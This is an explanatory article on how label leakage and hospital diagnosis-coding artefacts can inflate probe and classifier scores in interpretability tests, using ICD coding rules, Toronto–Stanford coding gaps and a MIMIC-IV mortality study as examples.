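# Label leakage and coding artefacts in datasets used to test model interpretability

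## How a label taken from a record can mislead a test of interpretability

Label leakage and coding artefacts are faults in the labelled datasets that researchers use to test machine-learning models and the methods for interpreting them. In label leakage, the input contains information about the label that would not be available in the intended task. A coding artefact is a pattern in the labels that comes from how people or systems assign codes rather than from the thing the code describes. Neither fault is limited to interpretability research. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gathered reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields and counted 329 affected papers.

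Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes internally, and researchers take a high score on a test as evidence about those computations. Suppose a team feeds hospital notes to a language model and finds that the model's internal numbers predict which patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as recorded in billing codes. The numbers could predict those codes just as well in a model that does not represent the condition internally, if the notes contain the word "sepsis" or if one hospital assigns the code far more readily than another.

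### Activations, probes, sparse autoencoders and AUC

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own list. A language model does this for every word or word fragment in a text. The lists can contain thousands of numbers, and a person can't tell what they mean by looking at them.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. The simplest kind is linear and computes ŷ = g(Wh + b) from the activations h at some layer, where training adjusts the weights W and the offset b, and g turns the result into probabilities. The model under study stays frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a basic experiment as having four parts, which are the original model, the dataset it was trained on, the probe, and a second dataset that pairs inputs with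 the property of interest. The property can be unrelated to the original task. For example, a researcher can probe a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative to see how it handles nouns and verbs. If the probe predicts a property Y well, researchers usually infer that the model has learned information about Y. Often they also assume, without saying so, the stronger claim that the model represents Y.

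A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the same activations but learns without labels. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it, an encoder turns h into a longer list z, usually several times the length, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many inputs. The first term punishes poor rebuilding, and the second punishes having many large entries in z, with λ setting the balance. The result is a big stock of features of which any one input switches on only a few. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, and people (or other models) try to name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

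Testing whether features are useful requires labels, even if the features were learned without them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a typical test, assembled 113 labelled datasets, trained linear probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and found that improved baselines could match those probes. If some of the datasets contain cues that give away the label, features that preserve those cues score as well as features that preserve the concept.

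Researchers commonly report a probe's success as an AUC. Pick at random one case that has the label and one that lacks it. The AUC is the chance that the probe gives the higher score to the case with the label, where a tie counts half:

AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The "label" here is whatever the dataset contains, right or wrong.

### Why the labels come from records

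A probe needs hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, and as Belinkov notes, this makes probing depend on existing annotated data. An obvious source is a structured record, an entry with fixed fields or codes such as a hospital's list of diagnoses or a row in a knowledge base.

Medical records are an attractive source of labels because they are plentiful and easy to obtain. Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, remark that most studies of how common sepsis is have relied on hospitals' administrative data because these give easy access to very large databases. They instead had trained physicians read the complete charts of 10,334 cases, which took from July 2019 to October 2021. Diagnostic codes are also, in a sense, expert judgments. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* notes that in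 MIMIC-IV, a public set of hospital records from Boston, trained professionals determine the diagnoses after reviewing signed notes.

A probing experiment uses the same column of codes to train the probe and to score it. A systematic error in the codes therefore may not lower the score, because the probe can learn the error from the training data and be marked correct for reproducing it on the test data.

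### Label leakage and its three forms

*Label leakage unmasked* defines leakage causally, as occurring when the inputs contain information derived from the target or otherwise downstream of it. The paper examines two public autism-screening datasets in which a rule computes the label from a questionnaire score and the inputs include the questionnaire items. A model given those items can rebuild the rule.

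Whether a clue counts as leakage depends on the task. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that used anti-hypertensive drugs as an input for predicting hypertension. The prescription is a fair clue for summarising what doctors already know about a patient, but not for detecting hypertension in a new patient, because it reveals the diagnosis. They do not divide illegitimate inputs of this sort into subcategories because, they say, judging them takes domain knowledge.

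Temporal leakage is label leakage in which the input includes information from after the moment of the supposed prediction. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a common way to produce it by accident. The researchers cut off the records of sepsis patients at the onset of sepsis, but keep the full hospital stay for everyone else. Signs of an approaching discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, then mark a patient as a negative. Diagnosis codes carry the same risk when they serve as inputs, since hospitals finalise them only after the patient has left. (Kapoor and Narayanan use "temporal leakage" for something else, a test set that contains data older than the training set.)

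When a record states the label, the text contains the answer, and a fairly careful search can miss it. *Note2Narr* describes a system that turns school counsellors' sparse notes into longer narratives. A mechanical search of those narratives found no label codes and no complete label copied word for word. A second search looked for a severity word close to a word for the student's actual condition, as in "moderate depression", and found such a pair for 14 of 224 students. Phrases such as "diagnosed with" appeared in the records of 47.

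Overlap means that the same patient, entity or text appears in both the training and the test data. The input may not reveal the label by itself, but it identifies a case whose label was in the probe's training data, so the probe can reproduce the memorized label. Lasko and colleagues recount that a well-known chest X-ray study originally split its data by image instead of by patient, so pictures of one person could appear in both sets.

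Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for probing grammatical knowledge. They counted the test items that also occur in the training data with only one label, which a lookup table could answer. These made up about 3% of a dataset on relations between nouns and 98% of one on parts of speech, the lowest and highest shares. They then removed these items and compared probes on trained language models with probes on copies that had random weights. On a dataset about splitting sentences into phrases, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12% (in relative terms) for the trained model BERT and by 25% for its random copy. Random copies lost more accuracy in 11 of the 17 datasets. The overlap had therefore inflated the probes' accuracy and obscured a real difference between trained and random models.

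"Label leakage" has another meaning in this literature. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) apply the term to explanations that reveal a class by highlighting only the evidence in its favour. This is a fault of the explanation method, so it would remain even if the dataset were flawless.

### Coding artefacts

One can clean every trace of the label out of the input and still have a bad test, because the label itself may be partly about the record-keeping. Write C for the content, meaning what is true of the patient, and R for the recorder, which covers the hospital, the person who assigns the codes, the software and the billing rules in force. The label is a function of both:

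L = f(C, R)

The concept that the test is meant to be about belongs to C alone. Averaging over the recorders gives

P(L | C) = Σ P(L | C, r) · P(r | C), summed over recorders r.

If recorders' habits lead them to assign the code at different rates to the same content, P(L | C, R) differs from P(L | C) for at least some recorders.

Hospitals differ in how they record sepsis. In the ten German hospitals that Schwarzkopf and colleagues studied, codes from the International Classification of Diseases identified between 10.7% and 58.5% of true sepsis cases, depending on the hospital. False codes were rare, with an overall specificity of at least 99.5%. The share of sepsis patients whose charts named the condition also varied by hospital, from 29% to 71.7%, and where the chart did not name it, the code tended to be missing. A probe that scores well on such codes may therefore be responding to the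 word "sepsis" in the chart, which helped to produce the code.

Differences between recorders help a probe only if the input reveals the recorder. Lasko and colleagues argue that it usually does. All of a model's input has passed through local processes of ordering, measuring and recording, so conditioning on the observations does not block the site's influence, and a powerful enough model can infer the hospital and exploit it. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) addresses the same problem in clinical notes pooled from several institutions, where a model associates features that identify a source with that source's mix of labels.

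### Two hospitals, worked through

Two hypothetical hospitals each have 100 patients, half of whom have the disease. Hospital A codes 80% of its true cases, Hospital B codes 20%, and neither codes a healthy patient as having it.

| | Coded | Not coded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 40 | 60 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 90 |
| Both | 50 | 150 |

For a patient with the disease, P(L | C, R) is 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B, while P(L | C) is 0.5. Now consider a probe that responds only to which hospital wrote the note. It gives every patient at A a score of 1 and every patient at B a score of 0. There are 50 × 150 = 7,500 ways to pair a coded patient with an uncoded one:

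- coded at A, uncoded at B: 40 × 90 = 3,600 pairs, ranked correctly
- both from the same hospital: 40 × 60 + 10 × 90 = 3,300 pairs, tied
- coded at B, uncoded at A: 10 × 60 = 600 pairs, ranked wrongly

The probe's AUC is (3,600 + 3,300/2) / 7,500 = 0.70. Its AUC for the disease itself is 0.50, because half the patients at each hospital are ill.

A probe that detects the disease perfectly and ignores the hospital has an AUC of only 0.83 when scored against the codes. Every coded patient is ill, but so are 50 of the 150 uncoded ones, so the probe ranks the coded patient higher in two thirds of the coded-uncoded pairs and ties in the rest. If the probe also ranks ill patients at hospital A above ill patients at hospital B, with both above the healthy, the AUC rises to (40 × 145 + 10 × 120) / 7,500 = 0.93. Choosing the probe with the higher AUC therefore means choosing the one that uses the hospital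 as well as the disease.

The shortcut is rewarded because hospitals code their true cases at different rates, and missing codes alone would not have this effect. If every hospital coded a random half of its true cases, the hospital-only probe would drop to 0.50. The perfect detector would stay at 0.83, because the missing codes would still lower its score.

A dataset can still mislead when all recorders have the same coding habits. Suppose both hospitals code every true case, but A has 80 ill patients and B has 20. P(L | C, R) and P(L | C) then agree exactly, yet the hospital-only probe scores 0.80 because the hospital predicts the disease. Recorders may also share a bad habit. Schwarzkopf and colleagues found that sepsis coding was more accurate for patients who had been in intensive care, so a probe that responds to signs of intensive care could score higher on these labels even within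 a single hospital.

### Decodable, represented, used

A high score can seem to support any of three claims, and the faults do not threaten them equally.

The weakest claim is that the label is decodable from the input, meaning that some classifier could recover it from what the model received. A probe on the activations cannot show that the model added anything to this. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that a deterministic model's hidden states hold no information that was absent from the complete input. The interesting question is how the model has organised that information. A useful baseline is therefore a bag-of-words classifier, which has access only to which words or record entries occur.

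The claim that a model represents a concept requires more than an accurate probe. The model's activations should carry the concept in a form that later layers could use, and should still track it when the surface cues change. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes probes whose accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, when researchers tested them on negated versions of the original statements. Those probes relied on something that did not track the meaning of the sentence under negation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise points to highly accurate probes that exploited the format of the task.

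The strongest claim is that the model uses the concept, so that changing it inside the model would change what the model does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between everything one could decode from a system and the part that its later computation uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the two can differ in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations between images no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, the swap flipped predictions even though probes recovered little.

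| Fault | Claim it undermines first | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal leakage | The label is decodable from the intended input | The probe had a later, fuller record |
| Overlap | The label is decodable from new inputs | The probe may have memorised the patient or the phrase |
| Stated label | The model represents the concept | The label is decodable, but from its own name |
| Coding artefact | The model represents the concept | The code is decodable, and the recorder is part of the code |

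The claim about use is missing from the middle column because no probe score establishes it, even with perfect labels. Barez and colleagues count it among the inappropriate uses of probing and recommend an intervention: erase the direction that the probe found, or copy it from one input into another, and watch the output. (Control tasks, which score the probe on random labels, address the separate worry that the probe is merely memorising.)

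An intervention does not correct a bad label, however. Suppose a model predicts billing codes for the two invented hospitals, and erasing the probe's direction ruins its predictions. The model uses that direction, but the direction may still encode the name of the hospital.

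## How hospital diagnosis codes are assigned and what they record

Clinical coding translates what clinicians write about a patient into codes from a fixed list. Hospitals need the codes to claim payment and report statistics, and researchers reuse them as labels. American coders follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), from two federal agencies, NCHS (the National Center for Health Statistics) and CMS (the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services). Under these rules, a patient's codes can omit a disease the patient has or include one that nobody confirmed.

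### From the notes to the code list

Suppose a 71-year-old woman arrives at an American hospital with fever and shortness of breath. Doctors admit her, find pneumonia on an X-ray, and keep her on her usual tablets for diabetes and high blood pressure. On the third day a blood test shows slightly low sodium. She goes home on the sixth day. In the discharge summary, a doctor lists her diagnoses as pneumonia, probable heart failure, type 2 diabetes and hypertension, but does not list the low sodium.

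A clinical coder then reads the record and picks the codes. CMS and NCHS want coders to review the whole record, but some use only part of it. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) cites an audit of British hospital trusts in which 48% used discharge summaries as their only or main source.

The coder first chooses the principal diagnosis, the condition found, after investigation, to be chiefly responsible for the admission. Here that is pneumonia, even if the emergency doctors first suspected a blood clot in the lung. The principal diagnosis therefore incorporates hindsight. If pneumonia and heart failure were equally responsible for the admission, the coder could normally put either one first.

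Diabetes and hypertension qualify as additional diagnoses if they required evaluation, treatment, tests, extra nursing or a longer stay. "Probable heart failure" gets the same code as confirmed heart failure, because coders treat an inpatient diagnosis still listed as "probable" or "possible" at discharge as established. (Searle and colleagues write that coders cannot code a "possible" diagnosis, but in the US that rule applies only to outpatients.) The low sodium gets no code, because a coder may not turn an abnormal test result into a diagnosis unless the clinician indicates that it matters. If the clinician treated the abnormality or ordered more tests, the coder may ask whether to add a diagnosis.

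Diagnosis codes depend on what the clinician writes. A coder can assign the sepsis code if a doctor writes "sepsis" on thin evidence, but can't add the diagnosis if nobody wrote it down, even when the patient meets every clinical criterion.

The coder also marks whether each condition was present on admission. This marker concerns when the condition existed, and doctors may take days to recognise it. If they first diagnose the woman's heart failure on day four but she clearly had it when she arrived, the coder marks it "yes". Keeping only the codes marked "yes" therefore doesn't prevent temporal leakage, because some of those diagnoses may not have been known at the start of the stay.

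The list becomes final after she leaves, once the coder has settled any questions with the doctors and the hospital submits its claim. If she has Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, the hospital's payment depends on that list. Software assigns the stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG), using mainly the principal diagnosis, the procedures, and any secondary diagnoses that count as complications. A complication can move the stay into a better-paid group, but uncomplicated hypertension usually does not. *TriNetX and Real-World Evidence*, a review of research on pooled hospital records, cites a study in which coding errors put stays into the wrong groups and cost hospitals substantial revenue. Hospitals therefore have more reason to search for diagnoses that raise the payment than for those that don't.

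### The ICD hierarchy

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) arranges its codes as a tree. In ICD-9-CM, the American version of the ninth revision, 250 is the category for diabetes. A fourth digit gives the complication, and a fifth gives the type and whether the diabetes is under control, so 250.40 means type 2 diabetes with kidney complications and no mention of poor control. Coders must use the full code, but researchers often group codes by their first three digits or by chapter to get fewer, larger classes.

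ICD-9 has 17 numbered chapters and two supplementary lists:

| Codes | Chapter |
| --- | --- |
| 001–139 | Infectious and parasitic diseases |
| 140–239 | Neoplasms |
| 240–279 | Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases, and immunity disorders |
| 280–289 | Diseases of the blood and blood-forming organs |
| 290–319 | Mental disorders |
| 320–389 | Diseases of the nervous system and sense organs |
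| 390–459 | Diseases of the circulatory system |
| 460–519 | Diseases of the respiratory system |
| 520–579 | Diseases of the digestive system |
| 580–629 | Diseases of the genitourinary system |
| 630–679 | Complications of pregnancy, childbirth and the puerperium |
| 680–709 | Diseases of the skin and subcutaneous tissue |
| 710–739 | Diseases of the musculoskeletal system and connective tissue |
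| 740–759 | Congenital anomalies |
| 760–779 | Certain conditions originating in the perinatal period |
| 780–799 | Symptoms, signs and ill-defined conditions |
| 800–999 | Injury and poisoning |
| E codes | External causes of injury |
| V codes | Other factors in health and contact with health services |

Some conditions are classified in unexpected categories. Septicaemia (038) is classified as an infectious disease, but sepsis (995.91) is classified under injury and poisoning, and American coders normally assigned the two codes together. A probe for "injury and poisoning" could therefore succeed partly by detecting sepsis.

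On 1 October 2015 American hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, whose codes begin with a letter and have three to seven characters. Searle and colleagues count 72,000 codes, up from roughly 14,000. The chapters also changed. For example, eye and ear diseases each got their own chapter, and immune disorders joined the chapter on blood diseases. Many codes have no exact translation, so a label defined under one revision can pick out different patients under the other. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and has only ICD-9 codes, while MIMIC-IV spans the change, so researchers can use it to check whether a result holds under both revisions.

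### Codes compared with blood tests

Checking a code normally means rereading the chart. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes in the context of machine learning for healthcare* (Guo et al., 2024) avoided this by choosing seven conditions that a blood test can define: acute kidney injury, hyperkalaemia (high potassium), hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), hyponatraemia (low sodium), anaemia, neutropenia (too few of one type of white blood cell) and thrombocytopenia (too few platelets).

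The study covered admissions between June 2018 and August 2022 in three cohorts: 59,298 admissions at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, 24,639 admissions of children at Stanford Medicine in California, and 159,985 admissions of adults at Stanford. The two groups of children were similar in age, sex and length of stay. Each admission had four laboratory labels for each condition. "Abnormal" meant a result outside the hospital's own reference range. "Mild", "moderate" and "severe" were based on fixed thresholds, and a severe case also counted as moderate and mild. A fifth label recorded whether the admission had at least one diagnosis code for the condition.

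Measured against the blood tests, the codes had a mean specificity of 0.984, so patients who tested negative for a condition rarely had its code. Mean sensitivity was 0.203, so on average only about one in five patients who tested positive had the code. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.213.

The two children's hospitals also assigned diagnosis codes at very different rates. The percentages below are shares of all admissions. The odds ratio compares the odds of having the code at Stanford with those in Toronto, adjusted for age group and for repeated admissions of the same child.

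| Condition | Toronto: severe by blood test | Toronto: coded | Stanford: severe by blood test | Stanford: coded | Odds ratio for the code (99.9% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acute kidney injury | 1.0% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 4.6% | 15.1 (11.3–20.0) |
| Hyperkalaemia | 1.4% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 18.4 (10.1–33.4) |
| Hypoglycaemia | 1.8% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 4.3 (3.1–5.8) |
| Hyponatraemia | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 4.2 (3.4–5.2) |
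| Neutropenia | 3.9% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 2.2 (1.7–2.7) |
| Anaemia | 4.5% | 1.6% | 7.8% | 17.2% | 9.7 (8.3–11.3) |
| Thrombocytopenia | 3.9% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 8.7% | 14.8 (10.7–20.6) |

The odds ratios for the laboratory labels ranged only from 0.7 to 2.9, so differences in the patients' blood cannot account for most of the gap. Hyperkalaemia is the clearest example. Toronto had 810 admissions with severely high potassium and 38 with the hyperkalaemia code, so the code identified less than 5% of severe cases even if every coded admission was severe. At Stanford, which had 353 coded admissions and 588 severe cases, the code identified at most 60%.

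These counts let us repeat the hospital-only probe from the earlier example with two real hospitals. We pool the children's admissions and give every child at Stanford a score of 1 and every child in Toronto a score of 0. The probe's AUC is 0.82 against the thrombocytopenia codes but only 0.53 against severe thrombocytopenia in the blood tests. For neutropenia, the AUC is 0.61 against the codes and 0.46 against the severe blood results. The last figure is below 0.5 because severe neutropenia was more common in Toronto.

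The blood tests are also an imperfect standard. Toronto ordered fewer of them, which probably hid some true cases and so made the coding there look better than it was. A more serious objection is that the American rules forbid coding an abnormal result that the clinician considers unimportant, so part of the low sensitivity reflects correct coding. Guo et al. also acknowledge that the hospitals' record software and data processing may have contributed to the gap, but a gap with those causes would still be a coding artefact in a probing experiment.

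The problem also exists within a single hospital. Guo et al. ranked hospital units by how often their patients had each condition, once using blood tests and once using diagnosis codes. At Stanford the two rankings agreed fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.51 for hyponatraemia to 0.87 for neutropenia. In Toronto the correlations ranged from 0.01 for hypoglycaemia to 0.36 for anaemia, so units with many affected children often did not have many codes for the condition.

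### Missing codes in MIMIC-III

Much of the research on automatic coding uses MIMIC-III, and nobody has recoded the whole dataset. Searle and colleagues estimate that having two coders each work through all 52,726 admissions would take about 115 weeks and cost $316,000. They used a cheaper method, based on the lists of discharge diagnoses that appear in about 92% of the discharge summaries. A program called MedCAT, which recognises medical terms and links them to standard concepts, translated these lists into ICD-9 codes, limited to the 400 most frequent in the dataset. Searle and colleagues counted a code as potentially missing if MedCAT found it but the hospital had not assigned it. A doctoral student and a qualified coder then checked up to ten of these finds for each code and judged 88% of them correct.

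For the ten most frequent codes, the share of potentially missing occurrences ranged from 0 to 35%. The most frequent code, unspecified hypertension (401.9), had 3,312 potentially missing occurrences, or 16%. Searle and colleagues suspect that common conditions that are seldom the main reason for intensive care, such as hypertension, are the easiest to omit. The payment rules would also make these omissions more likely.

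They also found that longer lists of diagnoses had more potentially missing codes (correlation 0.50), and took this as a sign that hurried coders overlook diagnoses in complicated cases. This is weak evidence, because a longer list also gives MedCAT more chances to propose a wrong code.

The 35% could be too high because MedCAT may assign unspecified septicaemia where the coder found the organism elsewhere in the notes and chose a more specific code. Something similar could happen with hypertension, since ICD-9-CM has separate codes for patients who also have chronic kidney disease. The figure could be too low because the method can't detect a missing code if the diagnosis appears only outside the list or if MedCAT also missed it.

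For the three most frequent codes, MedCAT could recover only 25% to 39% of the assigned occurrences from the lists. It may have missed some synonyms, but coders evidently found many diagnoses elsewhere in the record. Deleting the lists to remove stated labels from the text would leave those other passages in place.

### Records of care as well as of illness

A laboratory result can lead to a code only if someone orders the test. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how much the decision to order a test reveals about a patient. The study used the records of 669,452 patients at two large Boston hospitals to measure how well each of 272 laboratory tests predicted three-year survival.

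For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with the odds of survival, whatever the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, the odds of death were 1.45 times as high for patients who had a white blood cell count test as for those who did not.

The time of the test was also related to survival. Patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally low count (93.0%) or an abnormally high one (91.4%) at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am for people who are well. The difference between inpatients and outpatients explained only part of the pattern.

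Agniel and colleagues then compared how well a test's result and its timing worked as predictors. Timing meant the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these tests (68%).

Agniel and colleagues object to calling such effects noise, because a model can use them to make better predictions. That is fair when the aim is prediction, but a probe that has picked up clinicians' level of worry will also look like a success when the aim is to find out whether a model represents a disease. How far this applies to diagnosis codes is less certain. Agniel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the timing of codes predicted relatively little, and suggest that test orders may reveal more about clinicians' concerns than the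 diagnoses they finally record.

The amount of data in a record also depends on how ill the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore select a sicker group.

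### What a code can reflect besides the disease

- The clinician's wording. A firm or even a tentative diagnosis at discharge can produce a code, and an unmentioned one cannot.
- The hospital and the unit, as in Toronto and Stanford.
- The person who chose the code. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, physicians who coded the same records mostly reached only moderate agreement, including on the principal diagnosis and on septicaemia and shock.
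- The setting. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* (2026) assessed codes that clinicians assigned in four Tasmanian emergency departments, where coding comes second to treating patients. It rated 66.8% of them accurate and 4.3% incorrect, with marked variation between the hospitals. The raters themselves agreed on accuracy only 69.3% of the time.
- Money. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses.
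- An older record. Searle and colleagues cite reports that between 20% and 78% of clinicians copy sections from one note to another. CMS and NCHS tell coders to leave out resolved conditions that have no bearing on the current stay, but the coder first has to notice that they are resolved. Codes can also go stale: *A software package for efficient patient trajectory analysis* describes patients who were receiving treatment for advanced cancer while their records still had the code for an early stage.
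- The year. According to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026), the update of 1 October 2026 alone added 190 diagnosis codes and deleted 30.

### Are codes good enough for broad categories?

Diagnosis codes, like all labels, are imperfect, but they may be adequate for some conditions and for broad categories of disease. The best recent evidence comes from *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 280 studies that had checked codes against charts, laboratory tests or other sources. The middle half of the sensitivity estimates ranged from 44.0% to 91.4%, and the middle half of the specificity estimates from 90.0% to 99.6%. Campbell and colleagues call this moderate to high accuracy for identifying people who have a condition, and high to very high accuracy for identifying those who do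 not.

In the review by Campbell and colleagues, the sensitivity of diagnosis codes varied by condition. The middle half of the sensitivities lay between 70.4% and 99.9% for neoplasms, between 29.0% and 82.5% for infectious diseases, and between 18.4% and 93.6% for endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases, though this last range came from only seven studies. Sensitivity can also vary a lot for a single condition, and the review cites figures from 36% to 94% for heart attacks. Campbell and colleagues judged 125 of the 280 studies to have a high risk of bias in the standard used to check the codes.

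When a condition is rare, most patients with its code can be false positives even if the code has high specificity. For example, if 5% of patients have a condition and its code has the average sensitivity and specificity that Guo et al. found, about 10 of every 1,000 patients have both the condition and the code, and about 15 have the code without the condition.

The claim about broad categories is harder to support. The ranges above come mostly from studies of single conditions, which Campbell and colleagues sorted by chapter, so they don't measure how often the chapter itself was right. Grouping codes by chapter does remove some errors, since a patient whose coder picked the wrong diabetes complication still belongs in the endocrine chapter. But it doesn't correct for a missing code unless the patient has another one in the same chapter.

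Grouping codes also does not remove differences between hospitals that run in the same direction for every code in the group. Anaemia, neutropenia and thrombocytopenia belong to the same chapter, and Stanford coded all three more often than Toronto. If they were merged into one "blood disorder" label, at least 17.2% of Stanford's child admissions would have it, because that share had an anaemia code. At most 3.3% of Toronto's would, the sum of its shares for the three codes. The coded rates would differ by a factor of at least five, whereas the rates of severe blood results, bounded in the same way, could differ by a factor of at most 3.5.

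A label can also be adequate for one purpose and misleading for another. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, compared a simple automated analysis of pneumonia records with a gold standard. The simple analysis came close overall, but errors in a minority of cases changed the estimated mortality substantially. Campbell and colleagues advise researchers to consult or carry out a validation study of the specific condition before relying on its codes. If a probing study pools data from several hospitals, the validation study would need to report accuracy at each one, because an average can hide a gap like the one between Toronto and Stanford.

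## Predicting death in hospital from codes finalised after discharge

Hospitals finalise diagnosis codes after discharge, so the codes partly describe how the patient's stay turned out. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these codes predict death during the same stay. The study used three standard classifiers and feature importance, a common interpretability method that ranks a model's inputs by how much they contribute to its predictions. It did not use probes.

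Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, is diagnosed with appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and several days later has a cardiac arrest and dies. Early in the stay, the only diagnosis available is abdominal pain. A model given the final codes also receives the septic shock and the cardiac arrest, which is temporal leakage if the model is supposed to make its prediction early in the stay.

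### The experiment

The data came from MIMIC-IV and covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patents between 2008 and 2019. Ramadan and colleagues used only each admission's own diagnosis codes as inputs, leaving out vital signs, laboratory values and medications to isolate the effect of the codes. They converted ICD-10 codes to ICD-9 and dropped codes that hardly varied between admissions. Because each code was a yes-or-no entry, this removed codes present in fewer than about one admission in 10,000.

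They divided the admissions by date, with 70% for training, 10% for validation (choosing the models' settings) and 20% for testing. They then removed all training-set patients from the validation and test sets.

The article gives two different counts of deaths. The main text reports 8,417 admissions that ended in death, or 2.0% of admissions. The abstract reports 8,573 patients who died, or 4.7% of patients. These can't both be right for the same data, since nobody dies in hospital twice and the number of patients who died therefore can't exceed the number of fatal admissions. The count of 8,417 is the relevant one here because the models predict the outcome of an admission. (The other figure has spread further. ACDIS's *Use of diagnostic codes in AI prediction models can inflate performance levels*, a summary for hospital documentation staff, repeats the 4.7%.)

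All three models did extremely well on the test set:

| Model | How it works | Test AUC (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Adds up one weight per code | 0.976 (0.973–0.980) |
| Random forest | Averages many decision trees | 0.971 (0.967–0.974) |
| XGBoost | Builds trees in sequence, each correcting the earlier ones | 0.973 (0.968–0.977) |

Ramadan and colleagues note that these results beat those of published models that also used many other parts of the record. The models in the August 2025 preprint also had age and sex as inputs, and their AUCs were the same to two decimal places, so the codes evidently accounted for nearly all of the models' performance.

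It's less clear how much of the 0.976 comes from leakage. The study had no comparison model trained only on codes that doctors could have known at admission, and such a model might also score well, since old and chronically ill patients die more often. The evidence for leakage comes from which codes the models relied on.

The logistic regression is also a bag-of-words baseline, since its only inputs are which codes occur. If a team fed the same lists to a neural network and a probe on the network's activations predicted death with an AUC of 0.97, the probe would have done no better than this baseline.

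### Which codes the models relied on

For the logistic regression, Ramadan and colleagues ranked the codes by odds ratio, the factor by which a code multiplies the odds of death if the other codes stay the same. Cardiac arrest has an odds ratio of about 220. With that code, a patient who would otherwise have a 1% chance of dying has a 69% chance, because the odds go from 1:99 to 220:99.

The random forest and XGBoost have no odds ratios, so the study used each software library's default importance measure. The random forest's measure, Gini importance, adds up how much a code helps to separate deaths from survivals across all the trees. XGBoost's measure, gain, is the average improvement each time a tree uses the code. The table below compares selected codes, with a dash where a code was not in that model's top 20.

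| Code | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Random forest rank | XGBoost rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subdural haemorrhage with deep coma | 390 (29–5,284) | – | – |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 (160–302) | 12 | 3 |
| Brain death | 113 (13–948) | – | – |
| Encounter for palliative care | 98 (83–116) | 1 | 4 |
| Transient visual loss | 96 (46–203) | – | – |
| Acute maxillary sinusitis | 37 (12–112) | – | – |
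| Do-not-resuscitate status | – | 2 | 1 |
| Acute respiratory failure | – | 4 | 2 |
| Superficial injury of the cornea | – | – | 17 |

These rankings reveal the problem to anyone who knows how hospitals work. Brain death is a form of death, so that code is almost the label itself. Palliative care and do-not-resuscitate codes record decisions people often make because they expect the patient to die. Without the rankings, a reader would see only an AUC of 0.976 and might conclude that the models had learned to recognise dangerous illness early.

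However, a researcher who looked at only one model could have removed the suspicious codes in its top 20 and left others in place. Brain death, the most obvious leak, is missing from the top 20 of both tree-based models, probably because few patients have the code, as the very wide interval around its odds ratio also suggests. Do-not-resuscitate status ranks first or second in the tree-based models but is not among the 20 highest odds ratios.

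The rankings also help identify leakage only when a code's name makes it obvious. Acute respiratory failure could be the reason a patient came to hospital or a complication that developed on the tenth day. The same is true of acidosis and pneumonia, which the random forest ranked fifth and sixth. Telling whether these codes leaked requires knowing when doctors made each diagnosis, which MIMIC does not record.

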